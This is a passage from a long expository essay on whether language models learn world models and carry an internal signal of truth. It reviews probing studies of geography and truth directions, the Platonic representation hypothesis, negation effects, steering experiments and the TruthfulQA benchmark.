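To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probes. They scored each place in that country by the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 50%. With the largest model, the share rose from about 7% when the country was in the probe's training data to about 16% when it wasn't. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the features itself, and noted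 that the network might still be sorting places into groups that didn't follow national borders.

### How much of the map is in the words

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the tests on places and historical figures with static word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. Each vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words a word tends to appear near, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without running the name through a network, and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. The probe predicted places' coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and historical figures' years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the set of vectors.

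Part of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. "Portland" has one word vector, whichever Portland the writer means. When Barenholtz used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles instead, R² rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for years of death. On the same names, the smallest Llama-2 reached about 0.9 for coordinates and 0.82 for years of death. The language model was much more precise about places, with half its predictions within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors, even though it had to work out which place each name referred to and the article vectors already specified this.

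Such vectors contain geographic information because people use similar words to write about places in the same country, which share a language, a currency and institutions. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of the American universities "UCLA" and "Purdue".

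Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position for each place's country would give an R² of 0.96, better than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and actual latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, though this was well above the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. No method could order historical figures properly within a century. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of a probe's training, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the places it had to predict.

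One of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama-2 has more of a map than this implies. He removed from the activations everything that a simple formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe could no longer predict roughly where in the world a place was, but the correlation between its predictions and actual latitude within countries rose to 0.55. So the activations do contain finer geography, but the original probe had mostly used the country instead. Barenholtz concludes that successful probes can't show that language models have world models, but he doesn't conclude that the models lack them. The largest model he tested was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and larger models may have better maps.

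Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why such maps arise. The months of the year are their simplest case. If *x*ᵢ is the position of month *i* in the year, they assume that the probability of finding months *i* and *j* near each other in a text is

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ),

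where Pᵢ and Pⱼ measure how common each month's name is, and C depends only on how far apart the months are. March and April then appear together more often than chance to the same degree as October and November do. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such statistics have the sine and cosine of the month's position as their main components, which puts the months on a circle. They found that circle both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The same approach yields a curved line for years and explains why linear probes can read coordinates.

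The circle of months survived in vectors of moderate length even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the season's effect on many other words. Writers mention snow more in some months and beaches more in others, so each month's position can be recovered from the words around it.

This result supports Sutskever's view, because it shows how something in the world that nobody states can shape the statistics of text and then the geometry of a network. Barenholtz's criticism concerns a separate question, whether the network has a map or only detailed information about which words go together. Word associations can carry accurate information about the world, and a network can build a map from them. But the network learns about the seasons only through what people write. If nearly all writers lived in the northern hemisphere, it would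 place "December" near "snow" even though December is a summer month in Sydney.

A map can be recovered from text about an imaginary place. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, counted how often the names of cities occurred together in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit*, and found that the counts predicted the cities' positions on the map of Middle Earth. They also asked people to place the cities, some after reading Tolkien and others after memorising the map. Both groups gave similar estimates, but the word counts predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's. So a probe that recovers a map shows that the text describes places consistently, but the map is true only if real places are arranged that way.

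### When people are the yardstick

Researchers can look up correct coordinates and dates in an atlas or a register, but much of the other evidence compares language models with human judgements. Even in geography, *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) reported that word statistics gave locations and populations similar to people's estimates.

Colour is the best-known sensory example. In 2021, colour words in text-only models matched perceived colours only modestly, but later models did better. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours, tastes, musical pitches and other sensory stimuli are, using only written descriptions such as colour codes and frequencies. The ratings correlated with people's in all six areas tested. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral arrangement of musical pitch, which reflects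 how notes an octave apart sound alike.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues had language models rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated on many scales. The models agreed with people most on scales that had little to do with the body, such as how emotionally exciting a word is. They agreed less on scales about the senses and least on scales about movement, such as how much something involves the feet or hands. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual scales. People don't seem to write enough about what it is like to kick a ball for a model to reconstruct it from text.

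Human judgement is the right standard for some of these questions. When people agree that orange looks more like red than like blue, there is no further fact for them to be wrong about. Barenholtz mentions earlier work in which word vectors recovered people's ratings of size, danger and temperature. People can be wrong about an animal's size or danger, because we can measure its length with a tape and count how many people it kills. Sharks kill far fewer people than mosquitoes do, so a model that matched people's fears would rank the two differently from one that matched the death toll. A high correlation with the ratings shows agreement with shared experience, but doesn't establish whether the model is right about animals.

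Plausibility raises the same problem. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how language models distinguish things that could happen from things that couldn't. Their categories range from the probable (chilling a drink using ice) through the improbable (using snow) and the impossible (using fire) to the inconceivable (using yesterday). They took pairs of sentences that differed in this way and recorded a model's activations at the final full stop. Subtracting one list of activations from the other, and averaging over many pairs, gives a direction:

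v = average of (r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ and r₋ are the activations for, say, the probable sentence and the impossible one. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along v.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method worked as well as or better than comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, sometimes by a wide margin. It also worked for kinds of impossibility that hadn't been used to find the direction, such as a person being born with two wings. During training, the direction separating the inconceivable from everything else emerged first, and the one separating the improbable from the impossible emerged last. Young children also find that last distinction hard. So a model's representation of what can happen doesn't depend only on which sentences are likely.

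Lepori and colleagues then used the directions to predict how people classify events. For each event they fitted a formula to the human answers about all the other events and used it to predict the answers about this one. The results for one model, Gemma-2-9B, include these:

| Someone is about to ... | Share of people who said "possible" | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
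|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions reproduce people's certainty about the car and their doubts about five days without sleep. But people can stay awake that long. Randy Gardner, a Californian teenager, stayed awake for eleven days in the 1960s. Nearly half the people in the study were therefore wrong, and a formula that matched their answers perfectly would give 53%. We can't infer that the model shares their doubts, because Lepori and colleagues fitted the formula to human answers. To find out whether the directions lie closer to the facts or to opinion, someone would need a list of events that people misjudge, classified without using human answers.

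### Do different models converge on reality?

A more ambitious argument for the first answer compares models with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They regard images and texts as different shadows of one world, as in Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things on a wall. They argue that as networks get larger and learn more tasks, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network has seen only pictures and another only text. The simplest explanation would be that the networks are all approaching a representation of the reality behind the data.

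To test this, we need to compare networks whose activations have nothing obvious in common. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. They took pictures with their captions from Wikipedia, and gave the pictures to one network and the captions to another. For each item *i*, let A(*i*) be the set of *k* items whose pictures the first network represents most similarly, and B(*i*) the corresponding set for the captions. The similarity of the two networks is

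m = average over all items of |A(*i*) ∩ B(*i*)| / *k*,

the average share of neighbours they have in common. With about a thousand items and *k* = 10, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher against vision models, up to about 0.16. That is far above chance, but it means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues themselves left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences that remain to be explained.

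Their theoretical argument assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the events behind it. They acknowledge that real pictures and texts don't. For example, a caption can't convey everything about a total eclipse, and a photograph can't show that someone believes in free speech. So the networks should converge, at most, on what the two kinds of data share.

The shared part may also reflect people's choices more than reality. People choose what to photograph, what to write about, and what to mention in a caption. Two networks could agree because both have learned what people consider important or similar. For models trained on text, Karkada and colleagues' account supports a similar explanation, because any model that learns the same word statistics should acquire the same circles and lines. We could learn little about reality from such agreement beyond what the statistics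 already contain.

Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, points out that similarity scores can rise merely because networks get wider or deeper. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled items, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, though networks still agreed about which items were close neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, also from 2026, Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that even this agreement drops sharply when the test uses millions of items instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a poodle may be any other dogs, so two networks can agree by grouping dogs together, but in a very large one they have to make finer distinctions among dogs to agree. Megan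 Tjandrasuwita and colleagues had shown in 2025 that networks' alignment depends on how much information the two kinds of data share.

Pictures could still be a useful check on text, because photographs show that bananas are yellow whether or not writers mention it. If a text-only model agreed with a vision model on something most writers get wrong, that would be much better evidence for Sutskever's view than a rise in average similarity over a thousand Wikipedia pictures.

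### Asking about Toronto

Fulman and colleagues tested language models on places whose locations people commonly misjudge. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 for the direction from one city to another, ten times for each of 14 pairs. In seven of the pairs, the position of the larger region around a city suggests the wrong answer. Canada's position, for example, makes Toronto seem farther north than it is.

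| | Pairs where the region misleads | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 86% |
| Llama-2 | 7% | 89% |

All three models got the direction between Rome and Philadelphia wrong every time. Rome is further north, but many people assume the opposite, so the error could be a sign that the models represent people's reports rather than the world. GPT-4's errors don't show that its internal map was wrong, however, because it gave the common wrong answer about Toronto even when it had just printed the correct coordinates of both cities.

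Fourteen questions is also a very small sample, and the misleading pairs were harder in another way. The line from Portland to Toronto runs only 4 degrees south of due east, and the models usually got the "east" part right. GPT-4 also failed all ten times on Quito and New York, a pair where Fulman and colleagues hadn't expected the regions to mislead. These models are from 2023, and a current model that worked through the coordinates before answering would probably do much better. That would show that it could calculate the answer, but it wouldn't show what map it has.

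Researchers could test this more directly by training a probe only on places that people locate correctly, then using it to read the positions of places that people get wrong. Toronto wouldn't be a good choice because it is less than two degrees of latitude south of Portland, or about 200 kilometres, while the probe on the smallest Llama-2 was typically off by over 700 kilometres. The test needs larger mistakes by people or a more accurate probe. Barenholtz proposes a similar test, using items whose location or date differs from what their names and neighbouring words would suggest.

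Even a correct reading wouldn't settle the matter if the texts included an atlas, because the network might have learned which reports to follow. Ruyant would expect that result too, since makers favour pages that resemble reference works. The most revealing cases would be ones where every explicit statement is wrong but other evidence in the text points to the truth. Suppose every guidebook puts two towns 50 kilometres apart, while train timetables and accounts of the walk imply 80. The network should encode 50 if it represents what people report about the distance, and something closer to 80 if it represents the towns. Such cases are rare in ordinary text, and it is hard to rule out that someone wrote down the right figure, but researchers can create them by training networks on text whose errors they control.

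## Whether models carry an internal signal of truth

Many researchers think that language models contain a pattern of activation that depends on whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. A model could contain accurate information about cities and dates without such a pattern, just as an atlas lets a reader check the sentence "Toronto is north of Portland" without containing that sentence or marking it as true or false. If the researchers are right, a model could use the pattern to prefer a true continuation to one that is merely likely.

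### The case that there are no propositions inside

Mácha (2026) argues in *Language Without Propositions* that current language models have no internal signal of truth. Mácha builds on a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that a language model contains nothing that corresponds to a proposition such as "the capital of France is Paris", only blends of things that tend to occur together. Mácha reasons that a model would have to represent truth to output only truths, and that it would therefore have to represent propositions, since only propositions can be true or false. But language models represent meaning token by token, so truth can't constrain what they output. On this view, a model would make things up even if every sentence in its training data were true.

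Mácha sets three conditions for an internal state to count as a proposition. It must have a truth value, or a probability of being true. People must be able to find it and change it without disturbing other propositions. And the system's training or design must tie it to a state of affairs that people can verify, or to a reliable stand-in such as a curated database. Mácha's best evidence concerns the second condition. Researchers edited a model that had named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it answered "Windhoek", but the edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" for the capital of Russia.

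This shows that the network stores facts in overlapping ways. But a network could still compute whether each sentence is true when it reads it. The activations at the final full stop can draw on every earlier token, so they could in principle carry a single truth value for the whole sentence. Mácha accepts that probing studies have found directions related to truth, so the thesis depends partly on what those directions are.

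### The search for a truth direction

The search began in 2022 and 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a signal of truth without telling their method which statements were true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false, and searched the activations for a pattern whose scores satisfied

P(S) ≈ 1 − P(not S).

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead trained a small neural network on activations from sentences they had labelled true or false, and it classified new sentences well. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that they could do this much more simply by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting truth direction also separated true from false statements on other topics.

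However, high accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that researchers can only test probes on statements whose truth is already settled, and the true ones share many other properties. For example, they are easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that detected common belief would be just as accurate. The rule about negations doesn't exclude this possibility, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

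Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, which a state can meet to varying degrees. It should be *accurate* about statements we would expect the model to get right. It should be *coherent*, so that a paraphrase gets the same verdict, a negation gets the opposite one, and the method also works for sentences joined by "and". It should be *uniform*, marking truth the same way across subjects such as cities and numbers. The model should also *use* it to produce its output. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model trained on lies might reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

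There is good evidence that the signal is accurate when the facts are well known. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied 14 small models using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The study compared activations at the final full stop, which is the same token in both sentences, so any difference in activations came from the network's computation. Vicidomini then took the direction along which the pairs differed most. Finding this direction doesn't require knowing which sentence in each pair is true, but someone has to decide which end to call "true".

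The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement lies further towards the "true" end than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the direction gets everything backwards. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Facts | Direction of greatest difference | Linear probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
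| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

(CounterFact is a collection of simple facts with false alternatives, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong.)

Vicidomini concludes from the gap between the columns that truth takes up more dimensions when a model hasn't learned the facts. But a linear probe also uses a single direction, chosen to fit the labels, so the gap only shows that the direction along which the pairs differ most isn't always the best one for telling true from false. The comparison across models doesn't clearly support the conclusion either. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 completed slightly fewer facts correctly than the base version (34% against 36%), yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098).

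The drop from the first row to the second is easier to interpret, because Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts, and a signal of truth should be weaker where the model has little relevant information.

### What the word "not" revealed

Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method was also unreliable on negations, so neither method was simply detecting truth.

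In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation that uses two directions instead of one. As an invented example, suppose the network gives each statement two coordinates. The first is 2 if the statement is true and −2 if it is false. The second is 3 if the city is in the country and −3 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains the word "not". In affirmative statements the two coordinates always have the same sign, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns to add the coordinates, with weights of 2 and 3.

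| Statement | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is in Australia (true) | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Canberra is in France (false) | −2 | −3 | −13 |
| Canberra is not in France (true) | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| Canberra is not in Australia (false) | −2 | 3 | 5 |

If a positive score means "true", the probe gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong. To repair it, let t_A be the direction from false to true among affirmative sentences, and t_N the same direction among negated ones. Then

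t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N.

In the example, t_G is the first coordinate, which correctly classifies all four sentences as true or false. The second coordinate is t_P, which Bürger and colleagues call the polarity direction.

Vicidomini's measurements closely match this account. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction for affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones, so it got nearly all the negated ones backwards. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the negated sentences. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, compared with about −0.38 in the example.

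In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced the two directions through the 32 layers of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements backwards. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

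This is fairly good evidence of coherence. The network seems to encode first the association between "Canberra" and "Australia", which it could get from surface statistics, and then the effect of "not" on the sentence. In the later layers, probes trained on simple statements about cities also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and". For simple sentences like these, the activations seem to meet Mácha's first condition, because they carry something like a truth value for the whole sentence.

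### From cities to sums

It is much less certain that the signal is the same across different kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on simple statements about cities did much worse on these. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the probe trained on shorter lists didn't detect it.

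Probes trained on arithmetic gave mixed results. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on average when Poulis and colleagues applied it to simple, negated and joined statements about cities. But it did much worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on equations with three. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

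Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models themselves could judge these statements. If a small model can't do a three-step sum without writing out the steps, we shouldn't expect its activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where the model should be right. The lists of five cities are stronger evidence against uniformity because the information was present in that case. Larger models, or reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering, might do better, but Poulis and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

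The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city, the direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, and probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to the city statements when the prompt included a question. Perhaps the network computes a true-or-false answer when the prompt asks for one, and otherwise represents truth in some other way. A truth direction found under one prompt may therefore not work under another.

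Vicidomini found that different categories of fact had different truth directions, and that the directions were arranged similarly in all 14 models. After correcting for measurement error, the average agreement between pairs of models was 0.798, where 1 is perfect. So the differences between categories aren't just noise. But this doesn't show that the models agree about truth, since models that learn similar word statistics tend to develop similar geometry anyway.

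### True, false and neither

A model that has never encountered a city shouldn't mark statements about its location as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most probes force a choice between the two. They propose three categories. If K is what a model has learned, then a statement S is

- true for the model if P(S | K) ≥ ζ,
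- false for the model if P(not S | K) ≥ ξ,
- neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds,

where ζ and ξ are thresholds between 0 and 1. "True" here means that what the model has learned supports the statement strongly enough. A false statement could pass this test if the training texts were wrong.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were neither because they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their method, sAwMIL, trains a separate probe for each category and combines the probes' scores into probabilities. It examines every token in a statement, because the signal might be strongest at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and have faded by the full stop. It also estimates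 how uncertain each classification is.

The ordinary probes often labelled statements about invented places and medicines as true or false with high confidence, and they transferred poorly to other subjects. sAwMIL did better in both respects. Its directions for "true" and "false" weren't opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the two directions effectively span 1.93 dimensions on average, where 1 would mean they lie on a single line and 2 is the maximum.

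That result depends partly on the third category, the invented statements. The probe for "true" has to separate true statements from these as well as from false ones. If the invented statements form a group off to one side, that alone will keep the "true" and "false" directions from lying along the same line. They may do so simply because "Staakess" is an odd string of letters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the method needs testing on more natural examples. "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807" would be a good one, because the name is familiar but a model could not learn from any text whether the statement is true.

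### Whether the model uses the signal

The standard of use matters most for the argument about world models and truth, because that argument requires a model's statements to follow from its internal states. To test it, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave models the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activations along a truth direction. They compared the change in the probability of the right ending with the change for a random ending of the same length, since a push might make the model more or less confident about everything. The difference between the two changes was largest for sAwMIL's direction (0.439, in units of the variation left unexplained), almost as large for Bürger and colleagues' method (0.411), and smallest for Marks and Tegmark's (0.155).

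These interventions show that changing the activations along a truth direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on the direction a probe finds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For both truthfulness and sentiment (whether a review is positive or negative), the direction that best detected the concept was never the one that best changed the output. When they repeated the comparison at different depths, the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

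The best direction for detecting a truth signal can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is the sum of a truth signal and a topic signal, and another contains only the topic signal. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the topic. But pushing the activations along that direction raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so it also changes what the network represents about the topic. Pushing along the first coordinate alone, which is the direction of the difference between the averages for true and false statements, changes only the truth signal.

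In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the directions that worked best for changing the output were closer to this difference of averages, which is Marks and Tegmark's method. This seems to conflict with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's finding that the method had the weakest effect. But the two studies used different statements and measures, and Sadeghi and Becker compared directions only at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

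An intervention also can't show how much the signal affects a model's output when nobody intervenes. Vicidomini found that the signal was strongest around the middle layers and that some later parts of the network counteracted it. Vicidomini's interpretation is that the network has shifted by the late layers from representing the fact to predicting the next token. This would help explain how a model can output a statement that its internal signal marks as false.

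### How text alone could produce the signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that learning to predict text could produce a signal of truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

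They tested the idea on artificial text in which every example contains two statements, each pairing a subject with an answer, such as a country with its capital. In a share ρ of the examples both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random. Suppose a network knows all the correct answers but can't tell which kind of example it is reading. Its best prediction for the second answer gives the correct one a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over the other answers. If there are A possible answers and A is large, its average loss in bits is

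−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ)/A).

A network that can tell from the first statement which kind of example it is reading has no loss on the true examples and a loss of log₂ A on the random ones, or (1 − ρ) log₂ A on average. The difference is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is called the binary entropy of ρ. So by inferring one hidden bit, "this example is true", the network saves 1 bit of loss per example if half the examples are true, about 0.72 bits if 80% are, and about 0.08 if 99% are.

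A one-layer network developed a truth direction even when 99% of its training examples were true. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches, and at first it predicted them just as confidently after a false statement. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the network became less confident in the correct answer after a false statement.

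Ravfogel and colleagues also explained how the network did this. It had learned nearly opposite vectors for each subject and its correct answer, so the two almost cancelled when the network averaged them. The averaged vector was therefore short when the statement was true and long when it was false. The network then rescaled every vector to the same length, which magnified whatever else the short vector contained, including the prediction for the second answer.

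This network didn't develop a truth direction when all the examples were true. Mácha argues that a network trained only on truths would still lack a representation of truth, and that holds in this artificial world, but for a different reason. Here the network develops one as soon as it has some falsehoods to distinguish from the truths.

A real model, Llama 3 8B, behaved as the theory predicts. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual one, the model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true sentences. Shifting its activations from "false" towards "true" tended to raise the probability again.

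The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. About 2% of the events were marked as not having happened, and two of these occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels like these record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that nobody died and no building collapsed would contain two "false" events.

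The artificial examples also can't separate truth from frequency. Their "true" answer is the one that occurs most often with a given subject in training, so the network would mark a common enough mistake as true. The mechanism therefore doesn't meet Mácha's third condition, because it ties the signal to what texts usually contain rather than to how things are.

In ordinary text, counting how often statements appear and learning which ones occur together could give different answers. Mácha cites a study in which the myth that people use only 10% of their brains occurred more often than the correction. A network that only counted would mark the myth as true. But if pages that repeat the myth also contain other errors, and pages that reject it are mostly accurate, a network that learned which statements occur together might mark the correction as true even though it is rarer. Ravfogel and colleagues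 could not test this with their networks, because they used random false answers, so no falsehood was common.

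## Experiments in which truth and common belief come apart

The artificial networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained couldn't separate truth from frequency. Most tests of truth probes have a similar limitation, since they can't separate truth from common belief. The third premise of the argument about world models is that a model's internal states are accurate because of how the world is, not only because texts agree. To test this premise, researchers need cases in which many texts agree on something false.

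### What a test has to hold fixed

| | Widely asserted | Rarely asserted |
|---|---|---|
| True | Canberra is the capital of Australia | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there |
| False | People use only 10% of their brains | The Renaissance began in Japan |

(Mercury goes round the sun in about 88 earth days, but about 176 earth days pass between one sunrise and the next.)

A system that follows the facts and one that follows common belief will agree about Canberra and the Renaissance, so we can distinguish them only with statements like the ones about Mercury and the brain.

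Those statements can differ in other ways too. A myth is usually a plain assertion, while its correction tends to contain "not" or "no evidence", so the true and false statements in a test should be alike in style. Frequency is harder to control, because nobody can count all the ways people have stated a claim on the web. The best-controlled experiments therefore train new models on text the researchers have written. Researchers can then make the false answer more common than the true one, to see whether the model still favors the true one, or make the two equally common, to see whether being true gives an answer any advantage.

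In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used statements like those in the table. They showed a model some obvious truths and falsehoods labelled "True" and "False", then asked it to label surprising truths and common misconceptions. They repeated this with copies of the OLMo3 models saved throughout pretraining. As pretraining continued, the models switched back and forth between labelling statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, so their ability to distinguish the two didn't steadily improve.

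The switches could be very sudden. In a similar test, the correct answers to some example sums happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the answer to the next sum broke the pattern. The largest model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Testing a model at only one point in training can therefore be misleading. The wrong labels also don't prove that a model lacks the fact about Mercury. Obvious examples fit both "label what is true" and "label what sounds true", and a model that contains the fact could still follow the second rule.

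### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, the best-known test of whether models repeat popular errors, in 2021. It has 817 questions, each with a false answer that reflects a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if models learn false answers from the web and larger models learn them better.

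The pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Even base models seem to improve with size, but they still score well below chat models of similar general ability. This suggests that post-training makes models much less likely to repeat popular errors.

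Some of the progress on TruthfulQA may come from stylistic cues in the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was likely to be right. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer per question.

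That version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked the right answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite a language model that reached 83% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. In May 2026 the top score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, from the small model Granite 3.3 8B, though the leaderboard measures something different because its models see the questions.

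Negation was the most useful feature, since the right response to a myth is often a denial. But it could mislead a truth probe. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features that usually go with a right one, and trained classifiers on the internal representations of several language models. With Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier trained on all of TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of the new pairs right. Training on a subset of 476 pairs, chosen so that the six features barely predicted the right answer, raised this to 45.0%. The first classifier had apparently learned to score cautious denials higher, whether or not they were true.

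This complicates a result that otherwise looks like good evidence for the third premise. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA in 11 models. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. They did far better on TruthfulQA's misconceptions than methods that rely on the model's output, such as asking it how likely an answer is to be correct, but only matched those methods on ordinary questions. Perhaps the models represented the myths as false even when their output didn't show it. Cho and colleagues checked that answer length and some other surface features didn't explain the scores. However, a probe that had found a general signal of truth should have transferred well to other questions, and probes trained on one set did little better than chance on others (0.39 to 0.66). Only training on several sets together raised this to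 between 0.73 and 0.91.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text in which correct and incorrect answers were equally common, so any preference for correct answers could not come from frequency. The text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, such as equations to solve and expressions to factor, with the steps written out in English. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

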